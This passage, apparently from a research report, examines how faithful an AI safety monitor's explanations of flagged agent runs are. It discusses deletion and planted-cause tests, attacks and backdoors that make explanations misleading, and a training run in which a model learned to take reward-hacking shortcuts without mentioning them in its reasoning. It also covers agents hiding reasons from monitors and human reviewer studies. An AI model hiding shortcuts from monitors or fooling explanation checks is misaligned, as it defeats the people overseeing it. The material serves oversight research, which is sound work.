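Some stated reasons pass a deletion test. Islam and colleagues trained a guardrail called ARBITER to list the words that make a prompt unsafe. Deleting all the listed words lowered its unsafe score by 0.44 to 0.81. The listed words also matched annotations with an F1 between 67 and 78 on the kinds of data ARBITER was trained on. The deletion result is evidence of fidelity, whereas agreement with the annotations shows only that ARBITER cites the words it was trained to cite. Listing everything that matters is also easier for a prompt than for a trajectory, which is much longer.

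### Keeping only the cited steps

The opposite test, for sufficiency, deletes everything except the task and the cited steps. If the score stays high, the cited steps are enough to produce it. If the coding run scores 41 with only the cited steps and 74 with only the upload, then the upload, unlike the cited steps, could have triggered the flag by itself.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that deletion and sufficiency tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a monitor flags any run that either reads credentials or uploads a file. In a run that does both, the credentials step passes the sufficiency test but fails the deletion test, because the upload keeps the score high. If the monitor flags only runs that do both, the credentials step fails the sufficiency test but passes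 the deletion test.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither test is correct in general, because a list of cited steps could mean either that the flag depends on those steps or that those steps are enough for a flag. The right reading depends on how people will use the list. A reviewer who has found an innocent explanation for the cited steps needs to know whether the rest of the run would still be flagged, so deletion is the relevant test. Sufficiency may be more informative for maintainers who want to know what kind of behavior triggers the monitor.

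A monitor could pass the sufficiency test by citing all 400 steps. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves that an explanation citing the whole input always passes, and that passing on one input guarantees nothing about other inputs. A team should therefore limit how many steps the monitor may cite.

The test is also nearly useless for explaining why a monitor cleared a run, because almost any single step from a clean run looks clean by itself and would count as "sufficient."

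### Changing one suspected cause

Deleting step 305 removes the file, the destination and the agent's reasoning at once. To find out which of them mattered, a team can change one and keep the others. For example, it could replace the outside address with the address of the project's own storage. If the score falls from 82 to 38, the destination affected the score. If it barely moves, the monitor may have reacted to the file's name or to the upload itself. This is the most precise of the tests, but it covers only the causes that the team thinks of.

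Mohammadi used the same logic to find out why the step-checking monitor did so well. Another version of the monitor had the same instructions but saw only the agent's final reply. On the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, this version gave the same verdict as on the matching clean run in all but one case, and that difference was apparently due to chance. The instructions alone were therefore not enough, although they made a difference when the monitor could see the steps.

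Another version of the test measures whether a reason helps someone predict the monitor's behavior. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a second model the first model's answer and reasoning, and asks it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. The paper measures faithfulness by how much the reasoning improves the prediction. In the coding run, anyone who believed the stated reason would wrongly predict that the monitor would not flag the run without steps 212, 214 and 215.

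### Planting a known cause

A team can also introduce something that could influence the monitor's decision and check whether its stated reason mentions it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, using six older models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts, choosing one from each pair and then giving a reason. The researchers added a false label to each text, such as "written recently" or "written a long time ago," then swapped the labels.

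In the table, the shift is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it carried the first label listed.

| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Reasons that named the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New or old | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New or old | Factual | 37 | 46% |
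| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual | −3 | 46% |

Across all labels and judges, the average shift was 18 points for factual answers and 23 for creative texts. The judges mentioned the label in only 10% of their reasons for factual answers and 2% for creative texts.

The last row shows the opposite problem, where the stated reason often names something that has almost no effect on the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it, or repeat the hint while relying on its own reasoning. A planted-cause test therefore has to measure both how much the planted cause affects the verdict and whether the stated reason mentions it.

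Deciding what counts as a mention is also difficult. In the same paper, when one language model reported that a piece of reasoning credited the hint, human annotators agreed only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for a stronger model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that an earlier test looked only for the inserted words, so it would miss a paraphrase.

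A monitoring team could take a few hundred runs that reviewers have cleared and add a line to each stating that another monitor rated the run high risk. If the monitor's scores rise but its stated reasons never mention the line, the reasons leave out at least one real cause. This would measure how often the monitor's reasons omit that kind of cause, but it wouldn't show whether the reason for a particular flag is genuine.

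### Repeating the explanation

If a monitor gives the same run a score of 82 five times but cites the credentials once, the upload twice and the run's length twice, a reviewer shouldn't rely on any one of those reasons. Comparing the cited steps works better than comparing the wording, which can vary without changing the meaning.

Consistency is weaker evidence than inconsistency because a monitor can repeat the same rationalization every time. Mohammadi reran, with two output formats, the monitor that saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Its verdicts and reasons were identical on all 441 runs, yet the faulty step often had no effect on its verdicts.

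### Edited trajectories can look abnormal

Most of these tests show the monitor a record that no agent produced. Deleting steps leaves gaps that may raise the suspicion score, which would make the deleted steps seem less important than they were.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that a general instruction-following model often treated text with erased or masked words as abnormal. When another model filled the gaps with natural wording, the text stayed within the normal range. This supports replacing steps in a trajectory instead of deleting them. A team should also make similar edits to runs that reviewers have cleared, to see how much editing alone changes the score. If those scores typically move by ten points, a four-point drop in the flagged run isn't evidence that the monitor relied on the edited step.

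Letting the agent continue from the edited step would produce a consistent record, but it would also change the later steps so much that any difference in the monitor's score could come from them instead of the edit. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed one action that a web-browsing agent had chosen and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the pages the two runs had reached shared only about half their words.

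### Faithfulness and monitorability

Even if a reason passes every test, a reviewer may not be able to tell from it whether the agent did anything wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties of a model's written reasoning:

- Visibility: people can see the reasoning.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.
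- Mechanistic localizability: researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behavior.
- Behavioral monitorability: a monitor can detect the behavior in question better than a simple baseline.

In the researchers' first case study, three models analyzed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in one model's activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This suggests but does not firmly establish that the stated reasoning had some connection to the answer.

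A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, yet it labeled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, 27 as partially correct and 3 as fully correct. It also labeled 18 of the 102 correct analyses as incorrect, so correct analyses got that label slightly more often (18%) than incorrect ones (12%).

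One analysis claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a string, could make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The claim is wrong, though it sounds technical and plausible, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human experts rejected it.

The test set was chosen to include many cases that a monitor had got wrong, so the jury would probably do better on ordinary cases. A jury that mixed models from three companies did beat the baseline at separating correct analyses from the rest, although one of its members often failed to vote. Still, two people given the same information as the original jury agreed with each other moderately well, but the original jury agreed only slightly with either of them.

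The second case study found the reverse. A model answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a professor endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases, but seven attempts to find a compact mechanism in the model failed. Checking whether the final answer matched the hint would have worked equally well, so the monitor's success didn't depend on the reasoning either.

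Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight list each link the claim depends on and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the coding run, the deletion test leaves the link between the stated reason and the score unsupported. The link between the stated reason and a correct decision by the reviewer is assumed until someone measures it.

### Faithful bad reasons and unfaithful good leads

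Suppose the monitor outputs "This run is suspicious because it took 400 steps," and cutting routine steps lowers the score from 82 to 30. The reason is faithful but a bad one for suspecting theft, because a difficult repair can also take 400 steps. The reviewer should give it little weight, and the monitor's maintainers should fix the monitor.

The reason that failed the deletion test could still be useful, because the agent did read a credentials file at step 212. If the reviewer opens that step and finds the agent copying keys into a new file, the evidence is just as serious even though the monitor's score came from the upload.

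If the reviewer learns that the developer had authorized the agent to use those credentials, they may consider the stated reason resolved and dismiss the flag without opening step 305. A line under the stated reason could prevent this: "Removing these steps lowers the score by 4 points; removing step 305 lowers it by 47."

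## How explanations can be manipulated

An explanation can change while the score it explains stays the same. Suppose the coding run still scores 82, but the explanation cites the run's length instead of the upload at step 305. A reviewer who knows that difficult repairs take many steps would probably dismiss the flag.

The people who build a monitor could deliberately make its explanations misleading, and so could anyone who controls the data it learns from. The agent also has some influence, because it writes much of the text that the monitor reads, and OpenAI has published examples of reasoning in which models consider whether a monitor might catch them. Ordinary training can also make explanations misleading without anyone intending it, as Google found in a case it described in October 2026.

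### Small changes to the input

Explanations can change even without an attack. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, especially those from LIME.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, adjusted images' pixels step by step to alter the explanation as much as possible while keeping the change nearly invisible and the predicted label the same. In a photograph of a truck, they moved the explanation from the truck to a cloud above it. Across 512 images, even random changes of the same size left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three attribution methods to manipulate.

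Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker could choose the new explanation. They made one image's explanation spell out "this explanation was manipulated." Their method searches for an altered input x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − h\*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, h\* is the one the attacker wants, g is the model's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. This worked on six explanation methods, and every image kept its original classification.

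Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's curvature. A gradient explanation gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, like the direction straight uphill on a map. Walking along a contour line keeps you at the same height, but if the line bends sharply, a few steps can turn the uphill direction completely. For a gradient scaled to length 1, they prove that

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q),

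where p and q are two inputs with the same score, d is the distance between them along the contour, and λ is the largest curvature in that region.

Many networks have sharp kinks, where the curvature is extreme. Suppose a monitor's score is the larger of two numbers, 82 for the credential reads and 81 for the upload. A gradient explanation attributes the score entirely to the credential reads. If a trivial edit raises the upload's number to 83, the score rises by only one point, but the explanation now attributes it entirely to the upload.

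Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network is fragile in such cases and the explanation method isn't at fault, because it correctly shows what the network is sensitive to at each input. But a deletion test would be more informative for the reviewer here. Deleting the credential reads from the original run would lower the score only from 82 to 81, because the upload would keep it high.

Dombrowski and colleagues address this by computing the explanation on a copy of the network with the kinks smoothed out. In the example, a smoothed explanation might give the credential reads 52% of the credit before the edit and 48% after. This needs only one pass through the network, while an older method that averages explanations over noisy copies of the input typically needs 10 to 50. The smoothed explanation is more stable but somewhat less faithful to the monitor that raised the flag, because it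 describes the copy.

A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every input. This only partly protects a linear probe's explanations from manipulation, because the language model that turns the agent's text into activations is far from linear.

These experiments used images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Changes to a transcript are easier to see. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack that changes explanations without access to the model's internals, and suggests that the attack could also work on text and tables. It is still unclear how well any of these attacks would work on a 400-step transcript.

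### Monitors built to give harmless reasons

A monitor's builder has more power over explanations than someone who can only change the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and knows that a regulator will check it. The altered records that LIME and SHAP rely on often look unlike real ones, so the company can train a detector to recognize them. The classifier it submits is then

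e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is the biased classifier and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get the biased decisions, while the explainer mostly sees the harmless classifier.

Slack and colleagues tested this with classifiers that decided only by race or gender. The table shows how often the disguise kept that feature from ranking first in the explanation. The harmless classifier used either one or two features. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the original.

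| Data | LIME, one feature | SHAP, one feature | SHAP, two features | Same decisions (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Community crime rates | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original model every time. Fooling SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions. A company that wanted to keep its model's bias intact would have had to accept those changes or build a better detector.

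A vendor could in principle use the same trick to hide that its monitor scores runs mainly by which team launched them. Deletion tests are vulnerable too, because a transcript with missing steps is easy to recognize as edited. Replacing steps with natural ones instead of deleting them would make the deception harder.

The builder can also manipulate gradient explanations, for a reason that *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves in general. Real data usually occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and a model's slope in directions that lead away from the data can be almost anything without affecting its scores on the data. Suppose every upload in a company's records is also a network call, and agents make no other network calls. These three monitors then give every run the same score:

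- uploads;
- network calls;
- 101 × uploads − 100 × network calls.

Yet a gradient explanation attributes the first monitor's score to uploads, the second's to network calls, and the third's to a very large effect of uploads that network calls nearly cancel. The three monitors would give different scores to a run that breaks the usual pattern, so the builder has less freedom with such a run. Since anomaly detectors flag runs for breaking patterns, this trick may be harder to use on their flags than on ordinary predictions.

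Later work produced a defense and then a way around it. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) describes the defense, an anomaly detection method that Carmichael and Scheirer published in 2023. The method compares how the model treats real and altered records, and a large difference suggests a disguise like the one Slack and colleagues built. It can also discard altered records that look too unnatural before they reach the explainer.

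Kumar and Kasyap got past this defense by training the model itself to produce innocent-looking attributions, which leaves no second classifier to detect. Their models contain a backdoor, so a hidden trigger in the record forces a chosen prediction. In one illustration from payment data, an ordinary backdoored model gives the suspicious transaction amount an importance of 0.41. After the additional training, the amount gets 0.00, and two harmless features, the card and the distance, get 0.22 and 0.19. On four datasets, the trigger's attribution fell below 0.02 while the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. The auditors in this scenario could inspect all of the model's weights, so even full access to the model doesn't guarantee a truthful attribution.

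But the trigger still determines the prediction. If an auditor replaces it with ordinary values and rescores the record, the prediction should usually change, whatever the attributions show. The auditor has to guess which features to replace, which is feasible for a table with 20 features and only 190 pairs of features, but would be much harder for a long transcript.

### Changing the data behind the explanation

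Some manipulations change the explanation without changing the monitor. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers and describes ten common kinds of attack. In one of them, the attacker changes only the sample of data that the explainer uses for comparison.

An explanation of the coding run would be easy to manipulate. Either all or none of the run's anomaly score is attributed to credential reads, depending on the reference case. Someone who wanted reviewers to ignore the credential reads could choose a reference run with the same number of them, and every number in the explanation would still be correct.

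Explanations can also change without anyone intending to manipulate them. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) found that classifiers using different measures of distance between records could perform similarly but have different explanations. The paper recommends reporting the choice of distance along with the model. A team explaining flags could choose the reference case and distance measure before anyone looks at a run, and record any later change.

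Bad training data can distort both the score and the explanation. An anomaly detector whose training records include undetected attacks learns to treat those attacks as normal. *X-WAD* (2026), a method for explaining anomalies in web traffic, encountered this problem on a dataset where the detector missed many attacks. Its explanations helped show whether the detector treated well-known attack patterns as anomalous. A team monitoring agents could do a similar check by planting runs that contain known attacks. If the monitor clears a run in which an agent steals keys, and the explanation counts the theft as a sign of normality, the comparison data probably contain similar thefts.

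### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing the task properly. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

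*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who measured progress by the hacking-related words would have wrongly thought the penalty was working.

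If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the 61% drop in hacking-related words probably came partly from the model using fewer of them even when it mentioned a shortcut.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Giving them up loses the high grades they earn, so training favors taking shortcuts without writing about them. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs.

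A training penalty may lead a model to leave cheating out of its reasoning even if the penalty doesn't target cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models on coding tasks that they could cheat on. Some of the training included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from drifting too far from its original behavior. With the penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One possible reason is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text.

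Companies also penalize bad behavior on purpose. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), a language model judges the severity of undesirable behavior in a training run, and xAI lowers the reward accordingly. If a judge like this reads the reasoning as well as the actions, the penalties could train a model to hide its reasons in the same way.

### When an explanation quotes the agent

Monitors often support a flag, or a decision to clear a run, by quoting the agent's reasoning. An admission such as "I'll copy the keys out before anyone looks" is strong evidence, because an innocent agent would rarely write it. An innocent-sounding statement such as "I need the key to test the storage connection" is much weaker evidence, because either an innocent or a malicious agent could have written it in the coding run.

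After training like Google's, the absence of an admission is also weaker evidence that a run is clean. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged nine bad runs and 1,000 clean ones. Suppose reviewers dismissed every flagged run whose reasoning contained no admission. They would miss about one of the nine bad runs if 11.2% of bad runs lacked an admission, and about three if 36.4% did. These rates come from shortcuts in one small training run, and the rates for theft could be very different. Reviewers can't learn the current rate by reading the transcripts. To measure it, they need bad runs that someone has identified without using the reasoning.

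An innocent-sounding quotation can also make a reviewer feel justified in dismissing the flag. For the coding run, the reviewer should check the claim about testing the connection against the upload's actual destination.

Training could also distort the monitor's own stated reasons. If a company rewarded its monitor whenever reviewers found a reason convincing, the monitor would learn to write plausible reasons, whether or not they were why it flagged the run. Similarly, penalizing reasons that mention a run's length might produce a monitor that still relies on length but cites something else.

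### Defenses and what they cost

One defense is to tie each reason for the flag to a log entry that the agent did not write. The computer that runs the agent can record that the agent opened the credentials file at step 212. The network can record where the upload at step 305 went, and the project's access rules show whether the agent had permission to use the keys. No such record exists for the agent's stated purpose, so a display should label it as the agent's own account. Command output needs care too, because it can contain the agent's own words, as when the agent reads back a file it wrote.

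Relying on logs alone would make detection worse. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o was much better at detecting reward hacking by coding agents when it could read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs. A company can therefore let the monitor use the reasoning to raise a flag, but require independent records before a reviewer dismisses the flag. The company would have to collect and store more logs, and some true reasons for suspicion will have no log entry to support them.

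Another defense is to compare explanation methods that fail in different ways. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack that changed one method's explanation of an image but had less effect on the average of three other methods. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although those built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME. A gradient method and a deletion test would be a more useful pair than LIME and SHAP, which both work by altering the input.

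But explanation methods often disagree even without manipulation, so disagreement is only weak evidence of it. A team would have to measure how much its methods usually disagree on cleared runs and investigate flags where they disagree much more. Running several methods multiplies the computation, and an attacker who knows which ones the team uses could try to manipulate all of their explanations. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to fix the explanation methods or make the models themselves more robust. If the fragility lies in the network, as Ghorbani and colleagues argue, changing the model addresses the cause. A team that buys its monitor from someone else may only be able to change the explanation method.

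The third defense is to keep explanations out of the training signal. Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident also shows that a company with such a policy still has to check what its graders can see. Explanations can also influence training indirectly. If developers discard every training example in which the model mentions a shortcut, the model still learns from the examples in which it takes a shortcut without mentioning it.

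Developers then lose the most direct way to improve explanations. They can still reward the monitor for correct scores, but that doesn't ensure good reasons, just as rewarding reconstruction did not correct an NLA that started with implausible claims. They could also reward reasons that pass a deletion test, which at least targets fidelity. But the monitor might learn to pass that test without giving more faithful reasons, so developers would need to keep other fidelity tests out of training to check whether the reasons had improved.

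## What reviewers do with explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer escalate bad runs and dismiss clean ones. In the experiments below, explanations often made people more confident and sometimes faster, but had much less effect on how often people were right.

There seems to be no published experiment that gave trained reviewers explanations of a monitor's flags on long agent runs. The closest evidence comes from people checking agents' ordinary work and from analysts who review alerts about fraud, money laundering and computer break-ins.

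### Checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web and runs code. The interface lists every step the agent takes, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent do several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's most common mistake, in six attempts, was to estimate the youth price after failing to find it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants also found the list of steps long and repetitive.

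The second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the agent's assumptions. Participants used each display to judge three finished tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

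| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the coding run might read "open settings, repair test, upload file," which looks reasonable whether or not the agent stole the keys.

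For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full list of steps, so clicking a requirement opened the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The table gives Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

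| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide, and the first two include zero. The rise from 73% to 77% is a rise from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. Judging from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, both extra correct judgments were on right answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but they were more confident about the 11 they missed when they used the new one.

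Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the display's green check marks may have contributed to that confidence. They wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account even when it was false, so participants saw a check mark beside a requirement if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Many participants also redid the task in a browser, which a reviewer usually can't do with a 400-step run. The researchers note that redoing the task could have evened out accuracy between the displays.

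### Where checking breaks down

People can check an agent's work and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the check.

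In one silent defect, the program ignored refunds it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The researchers followed 71 silent defects from the first check to the repair:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Participant did something beyond the required check | 65 |
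| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| Participant repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28, or 39%.

The largest loss at any stage was the 25 cases in which participants did an extra check but didn't check anything relevant. Many participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. An explanation that names a specific fact to verify could help most at this stage. It would help less in the five cases where participants had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant.

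Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that a defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases where one did, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, because participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they repaired and 5.8 minutes on the rest, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repairs. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks could therefore mislead a company about whether its reviewers are paying attention.

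Participants' attention also seemed to fade quickly. They repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It is still worrying for flag review, because with nine bad runs among 1,009 flags, a reviewer would see about 110 clean runs for every bad one.

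Feedback may help reviewers. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their repair rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could account for some of the improvement. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but more of the second-round checks were relevant. Monitoring teams could give similar feedback by planting known bad runs in the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

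Interviews with working developers suggest that these habits aren't peculiar to the laboratory. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. When reviewing, many relied on four shortcuts:

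- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar to them.

Some developers had good reasons for this. One complained that every correction meant reviewing the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. Still, the first shortcut would be dangerous in the coding run, because a plan to repair the storage test would contain nothing about a theft. The fourth shortcut may tempt flag reviewers even more than it tempts developers, because the reviewers are reading about a project that someone else assigned.

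Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that produce more output than anyone can read. If so, telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much, and it would be better to make the important checks quick.

### Fraud analysts

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts resemble flag review more closely. At a large online retailer, a model scores each payment for fraud. The company automatically accepts low scores and rejects high ones, and analysts review the uncertain cases.

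*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three of these analysts on payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time when they saw only the payment details, 51% when they also saw the model's score, and 57% to 60% when they saw the score with an explanation. Explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost when the score was shown, although the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant.

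*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same analysts, reached a different conclusion. It used the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague. It also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's time stamp. Analysts reviewed 500 payments in each condition. TreeInterpreter, like SHAP and LIME, divides the score among features.

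| What analysts saw | Average time | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments judged fraudulent | Analyst "sure" of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79 s | 49% | 19% | 12% |
| Details and score | 51 s | 49% | 12% | 24% |
| With SHAP | 67 s | 38% | 11% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 66 s | 41% | 12% | 33% |
| With LIME | 58 s | 39% | 8% | 36% |
| With random features | 56 s | 39% | 10% | – |
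| With irrelevant features | 62 s | 30% | 10% | – |

The score saved analysts an average of 28 seconds, but about 22 of those came from escalating fewer payments, because each escalation was counted as an extra ten minutes. Adding explanations made analysts slower than with the score alone, and more confident, without significantly improving their decisions. Placebo explanations worked about as well as real ones. Analysts rated the placebos much lower, but this made little difference to what they decided.

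The fall in fraud caught, from 49% to about 40%, deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. It wasn't statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real drop of this size. In flag review, a similar drop would mean that reviewers miss more of the bad runs.

This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which stayed between 81% and 83% in every condition that included the score. Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, so Amarasinghe and colleagues used a measure of lost revenue that gives more weight to missed fraud. Losses were 8.9% with the score alone and 9.7% to 11.6% with the real explanations, again without a significant difference.

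These experiments had only three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The second experiment is still the better guide to flag review, because it used a realistic fraud rate and compared explanations with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues made the same comparison but with far more fraud than analysts normally see.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations did help them decide where to look. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and suggested using the explanation to rearrange the screen so that they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. Both requests are even more relevant to a 400-step run.

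### Security and money-laundering alerts

The evidence from other kinds of alert is more favorable but weaker. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with four styles of explanation:

| Style | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s |
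| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s |
| "What would change the result" | 78% | 21.2 s |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s |

Rajhans, who works for a security company, didn't include a condition without explanations, so the study can't show that any of them helped. It does suggest that the style of explanation matters. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The third style resembles a deletion test.

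*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistant that suggests which background information to examine for each alert. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend an answer. Thirteen people who weren't security analysts classified alerts 21% more accurately and took 24% less time with the assistant. Because it provides both suggestions and evidence, it isn't clear which of them helped.

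*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that detects money-laundering "mules", people whose accounts criminals use to move money, and writes a reason for each alert. In a month of use by three analysts, 89% of alerts were worth pursuing, compared with 61% under the old rules, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. The analysts said the written reasons reduced their effort. But the company had also changed the detector, and a better detector could have produced the same gain without explanations.

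The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a small study in which a system with explanations cut investigation time by 37%. It also describes how 45 security analysts used GPT-4 over ten months. Their most common purpose, in 31% of cases, was to understand a command. A flag's explanation could meet that need by stating in plain English what the upload command at step 305 does.

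### Reported trust and correct reliance

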